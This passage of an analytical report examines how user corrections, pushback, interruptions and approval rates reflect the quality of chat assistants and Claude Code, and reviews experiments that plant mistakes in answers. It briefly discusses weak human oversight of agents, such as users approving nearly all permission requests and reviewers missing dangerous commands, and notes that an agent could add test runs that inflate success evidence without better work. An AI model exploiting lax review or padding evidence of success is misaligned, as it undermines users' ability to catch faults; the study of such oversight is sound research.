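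A new model could change these habits. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used the GPT-3.5 chatbot and then tried the GPT-4 one. Their wording had become quite uniform, but in their first sessions with GPT-4 it changed about as much as a beginner's wording does between sessions. These people chose to switch, so others might react less when a company replaces the model for everyone. Still, a change in corrections just after a release may partly come from users trying new ways to ask, so a comparison from a few weeks later would be safer.

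### Stable habits and falling standards

Neither study counted corrections. Zhu and colleagues used only the first message of each session, which the user writes before there is an answer to correct. Hicke and Tomlinson's instructions to the labelling model mention explicit praise and complaints, but these are not among the five kinds of behaviour they report. Their closest measure is the number of messages per conversation, which counts corrections together with every other kind of follow-up.

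The stability they found is therefore weak evidence about whether individual users lower their standards. A user's standards can change while her wording stays the same. The shop owner could open every chat with the same polite sentence for a year, while she goes from reading each script line by line to pasting it in unread. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Shankar and colleagues on "criteria drift", in which people's idea of a good answer shifts as they see more of a model's output.

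The Copilot study gives reason to be suspicious of any trend in figures that combine all users. Suppose that long-standing users correct 6 percent of answers and newcomers 2 percent, and that newcomers grow from 10 to 50 percent of the traffic. The correction rate falls from 5.6 to 4.0 percent. The average user's standard may now be lower, even though no individual has lowered theirs. For a company that relies on complaints to find faults, this is as bad as if everyone had become less demanding. But it would not be evidence that using an assistant makes people less demanding.

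Hicke and Tomlinson point out that averages within users can also hide changes. If half of the users grow more critical and half grow less so, the average stays flat. Their study also covers only a few months of 2024, which may be too short a time for standards to slip.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how users rate chat assistants, proposes tracking the same users for 6 to 12 months. This is mainly meant to separate real satisfaction from survivorship bias, which arises when unhappy users leave and are no longer counted. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and half of the other 40 quit, the satisfaction rate rises from 60 to 75 percent even though no one has changed their mind. Tracking the same users avoids this only if the researchers keep surveying those who quit.

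Chatterji and colleagues found in ChatGPT's usage data that messages per active user grew in every sign-up cohort, which they attribute to better models and to people discovering new uses. But this figure also leaves out anyone who has stopped using ChatGPT.

### Newer figures from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI now updates its usage data regularly, but the published series don't continue the Good and Bad counts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and reports topics, purposes, work use, regions, ages and the gender typically associated with users' first names. OpenAI's documentation for the first version lists 16 data files, none of which measures satisfaction. The public Good and Bad counts therefore stop in mid-2025, before the launch of GPT-5.

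The mix of tasks and users has kept changing. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia was the fastest-growing use and reached 7.8 percent of messages after a new image model came out in April 2026. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or older rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. If image requests still drew Bad labels as often as in 2025, their growth would lower the overall ratio, but the new image model may have changed how often they draw them.

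A newer paper, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users narrowed their range of purposes and subjects by roughly 10 to 30 percent. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a number that can only go up. For example, someone might try six kinds of task in the first month, then do four a month, including one or two new ones. After six months they would have tried about twelve kinds, even though their monthly range had shrunk by a third.

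Microsoft's recent research on Copilot also covers what people do with it. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, followed the workplace version from June to September 2025 and found a relative shift from looking up information towards writing and communication. They rate whether Copilot completed its tasks, but give no trend in completion or corrections. For *It's About Time* (2025), Costa-Gomes and Spielman analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations through summaries of topic and purpose, which are too coarse to show users' corrections. Conversations shifted over that year from work and technology towards social and personal matters, according to *Microsoft study shows people use AI very differently at different times*, perhaps because the newer users were less technical. If such topics draw as few complaints on Copilot as they do on ChatGPT, that shift alone would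 have made users' reactions look better.

Microsoft has told investors more about user satisfaction than it has published in research. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (July 2026) reports that Copilot's user satisfaction scores doubled over three quarters to a record high. The size of the improvement depends on what the score measures. If it is the share of satisfied users, at most half were satisfied before. If it is that share minus the share of dissatisfied users, the score could have doubled from 10 to 20 because satisfied users rose from 45 to 50 percent and dissatisfied users fell from 35 to 30 percent, which is a much smaller change.

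Composition effects are also especially likely when a product is growing fast. On another earnings call, Microsoft reported that satisfaction had improved by nearly 20 percent in a quarter, while the number of daily users grew by nearly 50 percent. If nobody left, about a third of the users at the end of that quarter were new. If existing users had stayed at an average of 50 points and new users had averaged 80, the overall average would have risen by 20 percent, to 60. The assistant may well have improved too, since Microsoft said that 90 percent of queries now went through a mode that picks a suitable model for each task. Separate scores for old and new users would show how much of the rise came from each group.

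## Claude: corrections as a sign of failure and of skill

Anthropic's studies of Claude count users' corrections both as a sign of skill and as a sign of failure. The AI Fluency Index treats questioning Claude's answers as a skill. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for its user. The study counts pushback as evidence that a session went badly, but it also gives users a higher expertise rating for correcting Claude.

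The same correction can be a sign of both failure and skill. When the shop owner writes that the price is in column four, the script has a fault and she knows her file. As signs of failure, corrections are evidence of the share of answers that are faulty, and as signs of skill, they are evidence of how often users check answers, notice faults and report them.

Suppose 30 percent of the answers novices get are faulty and novices correct 10 percent of those, while 15 percent of the answers experts get are faulty and experts correct 40 percent of those. Novices then correct 3 percent of all the answers they get and experts correct 6 percent, so experts make corrections twice as often even though they get faulty answers half as often.

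### Questioning Claude as a skill

For the index, a Claude model marked each of 11 behaviours as present or absent in each of the 9,830 conversations. One was "iteration and refinement", which means building on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. It appeared in 85.7 percent of conversations. The index would credit the shop owner with this behaviour when she asked again for monthly totals, while Chugh and colleagues' classifier would count the same message against the assistant.

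In conversations with refinement, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic therefore advises people to treat a first answer as a starting point.

Some of this link probably comes from how the index is counted. One question is enough for a whole conversation to count as a yes, so longer conversations are more likely to count. If users question 2 percent of answers, about 4 percent of conversations with two answers will contain a question, and about 22 percent of those with twelve. The real difference in length was probably smaller than that, so length may explain only part of the 5.6. The categories also overlap, because a user who asks why Claude summed the tax column is already building on the previous answer.

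The index could also fall because Claude improved. Suppose a careful user questions every faulty answer and no others, in conversations of four answers each. If the share of faulty answers falls from 10 to 5 percent, the share of conversations in which she questions an answer falls from about 34 to about 19 percent. Her score for questioning nearly halves, although she is as careful as before. Anthropic plans to follow these behaviours as its models change, and to interpret the trend it will also need to know how often the answers were wrong.

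### Less questioning of finished work

In 12.3 percent of the conversations, Claude produced a finished item such as a document or a program. In these conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, 14.5 points more likely to specify a format and 9.7 points more likely to refine the result. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and they also questioned Claude's reasoning and pointed out missing context less often. These drops were unexpected, because refinement otherwise went with more questioning.

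The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this and claimed in its headline that polished output makes users less likely to check for errors. Anthropic gave that as only one of three possible explanations, and the study could not establish a cause because it compared different conversations about different tasks.

To test the effect of polish, researchers could randomly give users either a finished document or the same content as plain text in the chat. If users questioned the document less, its appearance would be the likely reason. Planting mistakes in the content could also show whether users missed more errors in the document.

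Researchers could test whether precision matters less in these tasks by comparing users who asked for the same thing, such as a contract summary, and got it either as a document or in the chat. If the gap disappeared in that comparison, the difference in tasks would explain the original gap.

Users who check the work outside the chat, for instance by running the code, may paste in an error message when something fails. More such messages after Claude delivers a program would suggest that people are testing it, though successful tests would not appear in the logs. Each explanation could account for part of the drop.

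### How Claude Code sessions are scored

Claude Code's logs include some checks that chat logs lack, because the agent can run tests and save finished work to a project. The expertise study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model again read and scored the transcripts.

It rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, using three signs: how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it. The rating measures expertise in the task at hand, so an experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a novice. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she knows which rules a script must follow and catches the case it gets wrong.

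To measure success, the model first judged whether users had achieved their goals. It then scored the evidence for success and for failure separately. Evidence for success includes passed tests, saved work that matches the request, and a user's explicit confirmation. Evidence for failure includes errors, failed tests, retries and pushback. A session is a "verified success" if the model judged it successful and it contains at least one piece of hard evidence for success.

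A session can have high scores for both success and failure. If an accountant objects to a faulty script, gets it fixed and saves it, her correction adds to the evidence of failure and also raises her expertise rating. The session can still be a verified success.

### Experts correct Claude and succeed more often

The next table compares users the model rated as novices with those it rated as intermediate or higher. A session "hit trouble" if it contained strong evidence of failure. Anthropic adjusted the success rates for differences in the kind of work, its subject and estimated value, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

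| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The last row matters most for counts of corrections. Novices in trouble were about three times as likely to give up, and a user who gives up stops sending corrections. If a service gains many novices, its correction rate could fall even as more of its sessions fail.

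Part of the link between expertise and success comes from how the two are scored. A user who asks Claude to run the tests may get a higher rating for expertise, and passing tests then count as hard evidence of success. This can't explain the whole link, because "at least partial success" requires no such evidence and still shows a gap of about 15 points. But the same model rated both the user and the outcome from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made the user look more competent.

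The scores also depend on how much people say. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, slightly above software professionals. Anthropic suggests managers may direct an agent well, or may be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

When experts push back, they may also be working on harder problems. Among sessions that hit trouble, the average estimated value of the work roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Claude also took about 12 actions per message from experts, compared with five for novices. If both groups corrected Claude in one message out of ten, experts would make one correction per 120 actions and novices one per 50.

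*Learning curves*, the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), reports a similar pattern among users of the company's chat site. People who had signed up at least six months earlier refined their work more than newer users and handed over whole tasks less often. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 points within the same narrow task. They may have learned to get better answers, but early adopters may always have been more skilled, and those who found Claude useless had probably left. Claude also judged which conversations succeeded. Still, more refinement went with more success, which is not what we would expect if refinement were simply a sign of failure.

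### Less time spent debugging

Over the seven months of the Claude Code study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. Success rates rose among both software professionals and other users, though the main report doesn't include the size of the increases.

The tasks also became more valuable. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27 percent. It rose by about 43 percent for building software and 32 percent for fixing it, so the overall rise did not come only from people switching to different kinds of work. If people brought more demanding tasks and still succeeded more often, Claude Code had probably improved, and this is better evidence of that than the fall in debugging.

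The debugging figure is a share of sessions, so it can fall because other uses grow. If 33 of 100 sessions are for debugging, and the other 67 grow to 141 while debugging stays at 33, its share falls to 19 percent. Growth on that scale is plausible, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 percent of Claude Code sessions, and management, sales and legal work were the fastest-growing occupations outside software.

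Each session also gets only one label. If Claude writes a script, runs it and repairs its own mistake, the session can count as building. With a weaker agent, the user might have found the mistake the next day and started a debugging session. In that case, the share of debugging sessions would have fallen because the agent improved. But the share would also fall if users checked less carefully, because a shop owner who never notices that her total is forty euros short doesn't start a debugging session. Some debugging may also have moved to other companies' code editors or to automated pipelines, which the study excluded.

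The rise in verified success has a similar weakness. An agent can save its work and run tests without being asked, and if newer versions do this more often, more sessions will contain hard evidence of success even if the work is no better. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell whether anyone used the code afterwards.

### Pushback in public coding projects

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from public software projects whose developers had agreed to log their work with coding agents. They then compared the agents' code with what the developers saved. About 69 percent of the sessions used Claude Code.

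In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, and the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, even as new models came out. Developers may have asked for harder things or expected more as the agents improved. The definition of pushback also includes users changing their minds, and the labelling model matched human judgement on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 cases.

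The share of an agent's code that developers keep gives some evidence of how closely they check it. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the saved code, developers kept 65 percent of the lines it produced. When people and agents both contributed to the saved code, developers kept 56 percent of the agent's lines. Baumann and colleagues say the difference could reflect better output or less scrutiny.

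The security results suggest that users kept a higher share of vibe-coded changes because they scrutinised them less. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in these changes, compared with 0.15 in the shared work. Users pushed back about equally often in both, so the pushback rate didn't reflect the difference. This isn't conclusive, because the projects may have differed and two of the scanner's rules produced nearly half of all the findings. But it is hard to argue that users kept more of the vibe-coded changes because they were better when they had three times as many of these problems.

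The collection also misses some of the worst sessions, because the log never reaches the public project if a developer abandons all of the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20 percent of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100.

### A known drop in quality

Claude Code got worse for some users in spring 2026, which offers a test of how well complaints reveal a decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes. On 4 March, the company reduced how much Claude reasoned by default. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude lose track of its earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April, it told Claude to write shorter answers, which made its code worse. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

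Anthropic began to investigate complaints in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. It says that users who sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the causes. One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 of the agent's actions, according to InfoQ (2026). In this case, the details in some complaints were much more useful than the volume of complaints, which was a poor warning sign.

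Most of this decline fell within the last two months of the expertise study, yet success rates rose over the whole study. Earlier gains may have outweighed the decline, or the success scores may not have reflected it. Weekly scores for March and April would help show which explanation is right, and therefore how well "verified success" detects a drop in quality when the dates are known.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

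At the time of the autonomy study, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, but users could choose to let it proceed automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in around 9 percent of turns (the work that follows one message from the user), compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

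Anthropic interprets this as a different way of supervising. New users can refuse a command before it runs, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. They must watch at least some of the time to do that, so the figures do not support the idea that they had stopped checking. However, they left about ten turns out of eleven uninterrupted, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how closely they watched those turns.

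Many interruptions aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context in 32 percent of cases. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares were the same at every level of experience, interruptions to correct Claude or add context would rise with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 percent of turns.

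Users who stop approving each command may also give up little scrutiny, because many hardly read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them. In a test, paid participants blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

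Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product, and approving nearly everything is reasonable if nearly everything is harmless. But the public coding sessions suggest that users pay particular attention to plans. Baumann and colleagues found that the step where Claude finishes a plan and starts carrying it out made up 0.1 percent of all actions, but 14.7 percent of the last actions before an interruption.

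The higher interruption rate may partly reflect harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. The most experienced people in the study were also unusually active. The study counted only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Heavy Copilot users differed from light users from their first conversations, and the same may be true of these users. Comparing the same people's early and later sessions would show whether experience changed their habits.

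Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with better work needing fewer corrections. The evidence would be stronger if both figures covered the same tasks and someone other than Claude had judged success.

Approval rates will be harder to interpret from August 2026. On 14 August, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in a mode where an automated check approves safe actions, unless the user had chosen another default. A rise in automatic approval after that date may reflect the new setting rather than greater trust. Interruptions may also become more common, because users who no longer approve each command have to interrupt Claude to stop it.

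## Experiments with planted mistakes

An ordinary chat log seldom shows which answers were wrong, so researchers can't tell from it how many mistakes users missed. In an experiment, they can measure this by deliberately putting mistakes in some answers and seeing who notices. They can also give each group of participants the same share of faulty answers, which rules out a difference in that share as the reason one group complains less than another.

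### What the method measures

The formula e × k × d × v multiplies the share of faulty answers (e) by the chances that a user examines one (k), notices the fault (d) and reports it (v). Suppose researchers give 100 people a recipe that calls for a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon. If 40 people notice and 30 of them mention it, k × d is 0.40 and v is 0.75. The other 60 may have skipped the line, or read it and seen nothing wrong, so this count doesn't separate k from d.

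Most experiments measure only whether participants use the wrong answer, which researchers call reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people handle AI advice that may be wrong. All 18 examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. Reliance is an indirect measure of whether people notice a mistake. If a recipe wrongly calls for a tablespoon of salt, a cook may notice the mistake and use the tablespoon anyway, or may use less because she dislikes salt.

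### A lock that can't be fitted in time

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested whether people examine an answer less closely after the assistant has asked them clarifying questions. Each of their 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, with the help of a chat assistant. One of the three answers met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one. Half of the participants got each answer straight away, while the others first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers measured whether participants noticed the mistakes as well as whether they relied on the answers.

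In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock with a keypad installed within a week, and a way to let in a neighbour who would visit the cat on eleven days. The assistant could ask whether the participant would rather fit the lock themselves or have someone else do it. If they chose to fit it themselves, the faulty answer recommended doing so at no cost, but with a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The one-week deadline stayed on the screen beside the answer, so participants could find the mistake without looking anything up.

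The researchers chose broken requirements as the planted mistake because they were comparatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error that contradicted a linked source. How often users notice a mistake therefore depends heavily on the kind of mistake, and they would probably miss invented facts more often than the main study suggests.

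All participants sent the same prewritten request, which rules out differences in how well people phrased it. After reading the answer, they could accept it unchanged, or mark the parts they wanted changed and write what they would ask the assistant. What they wrote corresponds to follow-ups in a chat log, although the assistant never replied.

| | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
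| Answers that drew a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |
| Average review time | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Answers for which participants opened a source | 46% | 37% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for sources. The answers contained just as many planted mistakes as before, and participants accepted more of them. A company with access only to the requests and satisfaction scores would still see a clear improvement, because users were happier and asked for fewer changes.

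On correct answers alone, review time fell from 76 to 53 seconds, so the drop wasn't a response to fewer problems either. Some of it may be harmless, because participants who had just thought about who should fit the lock could probably read the paragraph on fitting more quickly.

### Two reasons for fewer requests

Requests fell partly because participants had less to ask for. Requests based on personal preference, such as having someone else fit the lock, dropped from 19 to 11 percent of answers. Participants who had answered the questions got what they had chosen on those two points, while the others got one of two options at random. Few participants found the questions a burden.

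However, the reduction depends on which messages a company counts. Someone who answers two questions sends two extra messages before seeing the answer. If those count, the average rises from about 1.5 to 3.4 user messages per task, even though users made fewer requests after the answer.

The other part of the fall came from mistakes that participants let through. The percentages work out to about 145 requests without the questions and 109 with them, or 36 fewer. About 13 of those 36 would have been about correct answers and 23 about faulty ones. Not all of the 23 would have mentioned the planted mistake, because people also asked for changes to faulty answers for other reasons. Even without the questions, more than a third of the requests about faulty answers didn't mention the mistake.

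Two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were faulty, far more than most users would tolerate. If the same acceptance rates held on a service where 5 percent of answers are faulty, clarifying questions would remove about 149 requests per 1,000 answers, only six or seven of them about faulty answers. The company would be right that most of the drop came from requests users no longer needed to make, but it would have little chance of using its log to find the few extra mistakes that users accepted.

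### Who noticed and who said so

At the end of the study, the researchers explained each planted mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants who had answered clarifying questions reported noticing 40 percent of the mistakes, compared with 50 percent for those who had not. In their written requests, participants across both groups had named 72 percent of the mistakes they said they had noticed.

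These figures fit the four factors well. Without the questions, k × d is 0.50 and v is 0.72, so participants are predicted to name the mistake in 36 percent of faulty answers. With the questions, the prediction is 29 percent. The observed shares were 38 and 30 percent, slightly higher because a few participants named a mistake and later said they had only suspected a problem or noticed nothing.

The visible correction rate, measured against all answers including the correct ones, fell from 26 to 20 percent while e stayed the same. Participants in each group named about three-quarters of the mistakes they noticed, so the groups seem to have been about equally willing to report them. If the drop is real, it comes from participants noticing fewer mistakes.

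But neither the difference in noticing nor the difference in naming was statistically significant. If clarifying questions had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large in about one in 13 such studies for noticing, and one in seven for naming. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a larger study would find an effect. Their study provides good evidence that people spent less time on the answers and accepted more of them, but only weak evidence that people noticed fewer mistakes.

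Participants reported whether they had noticed the mistake after hearing what it was, so some may have wrongly believed that they had seen it all along. They reported noticing the mistake in 162 cases and had named it in about 117 of them. If 20 of the 162 reports were false memories, the true v would be about 0.82, and k × d would be lower than it appears.

Participants also left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24 percent of the cases where they said they had noticed the mistake. They may have misremembered noticing it, or they may have seen the two-week wait and decided it was acceptable. Those who accepted it would have had a lower standard than the written requirements, but the study can't show how many did.

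Vague doubts were even less visible and would leave hardly any sign in a log. In 84 cases, participants said they had suspected something was wrong but hadn't worked out what. They accepted the faulty paragraph in 90 percent of those cases and named the mistake in 1 percent. They could have asked the assistant to check the plan against the deadline, but such requests followed only 3 percent of answers in either group.

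### Mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about

A comparison within the group that answered questions gives firmer evidence. Each scenario involved three smaller decisions, and the assistant asked about two of them. Every participant in this group saw one faulty answer with the mistake in a decision the assistant had asked about, and one with the mistake in the decision it had not asked about.

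| | No questions asked | Mistake in a part not asked about | Mistake in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answer accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Participant named the mistake | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Participant reported noticing it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

The last two columns differ significantly in acceptance and naming, but not in noticing. Participants who had answered questions named mistakes in the parts they weren't asked about almost as often as participants who had answered none. Most of the harm was therefore in the topics that participants had just discussed with the assistant.

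Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants who have discussed the installation may feel that it is settled and not reread the deadline. Or they may pay less attention to the deadline because the paragraph follows their own choice and seems to fit so well. The experiment can't separate the two, because the assistant always used the answers to its questions. To test them, researchers could have the assistant ask the questions but ignore some participants' replies, though this would introduce another mistake.

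Ratings of general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the two main groups, but the felt need to double-check fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a 7-point scale. A company that asked users only whether they trusted the assistant could have missed this change.

### Following wrong advice on puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles, and two-thirds could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

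People with access to the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent of the time, so they distinguished between the two to some extent.

The 80 percent overstates how much damage the advice did, because the wrong advice matched the mistake people tend to make anyway. Participants without the assistant solved only 46 percent of the puzzles. With the assistant available, they solved 71 percent when it was set to give correct advice and 32 percent when it was set to give wrong advice. Wrong advice therefore lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points, averaged over people who consulted the assistant and people who didn't.

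This is also why rejecting advice isn't the same as noticing a fault. Someone who writes "10 cents" after ChatGPT suggests it may have checked the sum carelessly, not checked it at all, or already had the same wrong answer in mind. This was less of a problem for Zheng and colleagues, because hardly anyone would come up with a two-week wait on their own when the deadline was one week.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were more selective and not just more suspicious of all advice.

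The experiment combined money and feedback, so it doesn't show which mattered. Feedback may have mattered a good deal. A person who learns straight away that the assistant was wrong can estimate its error rate without checking the answers, but few chat users get such immediate feedback. The shop owner may not learn about the missing forty euros until her accountant finds the error in March.

### Paying people to be accurate

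Money alone also made people more careful, though less so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer.

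In the fourth experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore paid, on average, only when they were more than 50 percent likely to be right. The researchers reminded them of these terms before every question.

| | No payment for accuracy | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 |
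| Right answers, AI available | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer, AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Right answers, no AI | 28% | 27% |
| Declined to answer, no AI | 32% | 41% |

The payments reduced requests for advice by 14 percent and made participants with access to the AI somewhat more accurate. These participants still got only 16 percent of answers right and declined to answer 8 percent of the time. They lost about 6 cents per question on average, while participants without the AI lost about half a cent.

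In a chat log, these more careful people would have appeared as a drop in use because they relied on the assistant less. A company might have mistaken that for a loss of interest. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked for answers elsewhere, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from checking.

The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, which would mean a lower standard. A simpler possibility is that participants applied the same threshold to an answer they wrongly believed. In the third experiment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake. If the threshold didn't change, better checking would solve the problem without anyone having to raise their standards.

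### Explanations and sources

The contents of an answer can also change how often people ask a follow-up question, whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant. Half of these answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants then gave their own answer and could write a follow-up question, but they got no reply to it.

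| What came with the answer | Follow-up after a correct answer | Follow-up after a wrong answer | Agreed with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 65% | 78% |
| Explanation | 28% | 28% | 83% |
| Sources | 34% | 47% | 68% |
| Both | 13% | 26% | 77% |

Explanations and sources both led to far fewer follow-ups, but participants accepted slightly more of the wrong answers with explanations and fewer with sources. A company that judged answers by how few follow-ups they drew would have preferred explanations alone to sources alone, although participants with sources alone got more questions right overall (53 percent, compared with 48).

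When answers came with only an explanation, people asked follow-ups equally often after correct and wrong answers, so the follow-ups didn't help identify the wrong ones. Sources made follow-ups more informative. A fall in follow-ups after a company adds explanations is therefore poor evidence that its answers have improved, and the remaining follow-ups may be less useful for finding faults than before.

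Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. About 70 percent of participants who got an inconsistent explanation still agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent.

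When the assistant was wrong and participants opened at least one source, they gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent when they opened none. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful to begin with. Most of them still gave the wrong answer, so a company that counts every opened source as a caught mistake would greatly overestimate how many mistakes users catch.

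Users who ask follow-up questions may still miss the fault. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, typing and copying of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. Some of those who relied on it most hesitated and asked follow-up questions, then accepted the false information. In a log, such a user may look more careful than one who found the mistake and corrected it in their own document without telling the chatbot.

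### How the experiments differ from everyday use

The stakes in these experiments were low. Participants in the study of clarifying questions received £3 and a bonus of 20 pence, and a mistake would not have left a real neighbour outside or a real cat hungry. People planning their own lives have more reason to check, and they know their requirements without reading a list. A participant can easily forget a stranger's deadline.

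Other features of that study probably made people more careful than usual. Participants were told to check each answer against the requirements, which stayed on the screen, and they had to wait at least 20 seconds before moving on. Most chat users have no such list and can close the window whenever they like. The share who noticed, 50 percent, may therefore be too high or too low for everyday use. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than either figure, because both groups worked under these conditions.

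Because the answers were prepared in advance, participants who suspected a mistake couldn't find it by asking about the delivery date. They also couldn't discover it two weeks later, when the bracket arrived. Everyday users sometimes catch a mistake only when they act on the answer, and a short experiment misses all of those cases.

The high share of faulty answers may also change behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants used an AI with an error rate of 10, 30 or 50 percent, and those who saw more errors used it less. A participant who finds one planted mistake may read the next answer with more suspicion. Users of a service that is usually right would see fewer mistakes, so they might be less suspicious and miss a larger share of them.

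The main experiments also asked each person to judge only three to eight answers, which left little time for habits to form. In the longer test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, human reviewers missed most of the planted dangerous requests, and they missed more as they went through more prompts.

### Planting mistakes in a live product

A company could avoid most of these limits by planting mistakes in its own product, where people work on their own tasks. But real users can act on a mistake before anyone tells them. Someone might order the lock, travel abroad and only then learn from the neighbour that the bracket never came. An explanation at the end of the chat wouldn't reach a user who had already copied the plan and left.

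In the laboratory, researchers can correct planted mistakes before anyone acts on them. An ethics committee approved the study of clarifying questions, and the researchers explained both mistakes to every participant before the end. Shaw and Nave told their participants about the mistakes afterwards, as did Kim and colleagues.

Asking for consent would help in a live product, but it would distort the measurement, because a user who has just agreed to receive false answers will probably check more than before. The company could ask for volunteers, tell them that a few answers over several months will contain mistakes, and hope that the effect of the warning fades. It would still have to exclude subjects such as medicine and money, and reveal each mistake before the user could act on it. The volunteers might also be more careful than other users.

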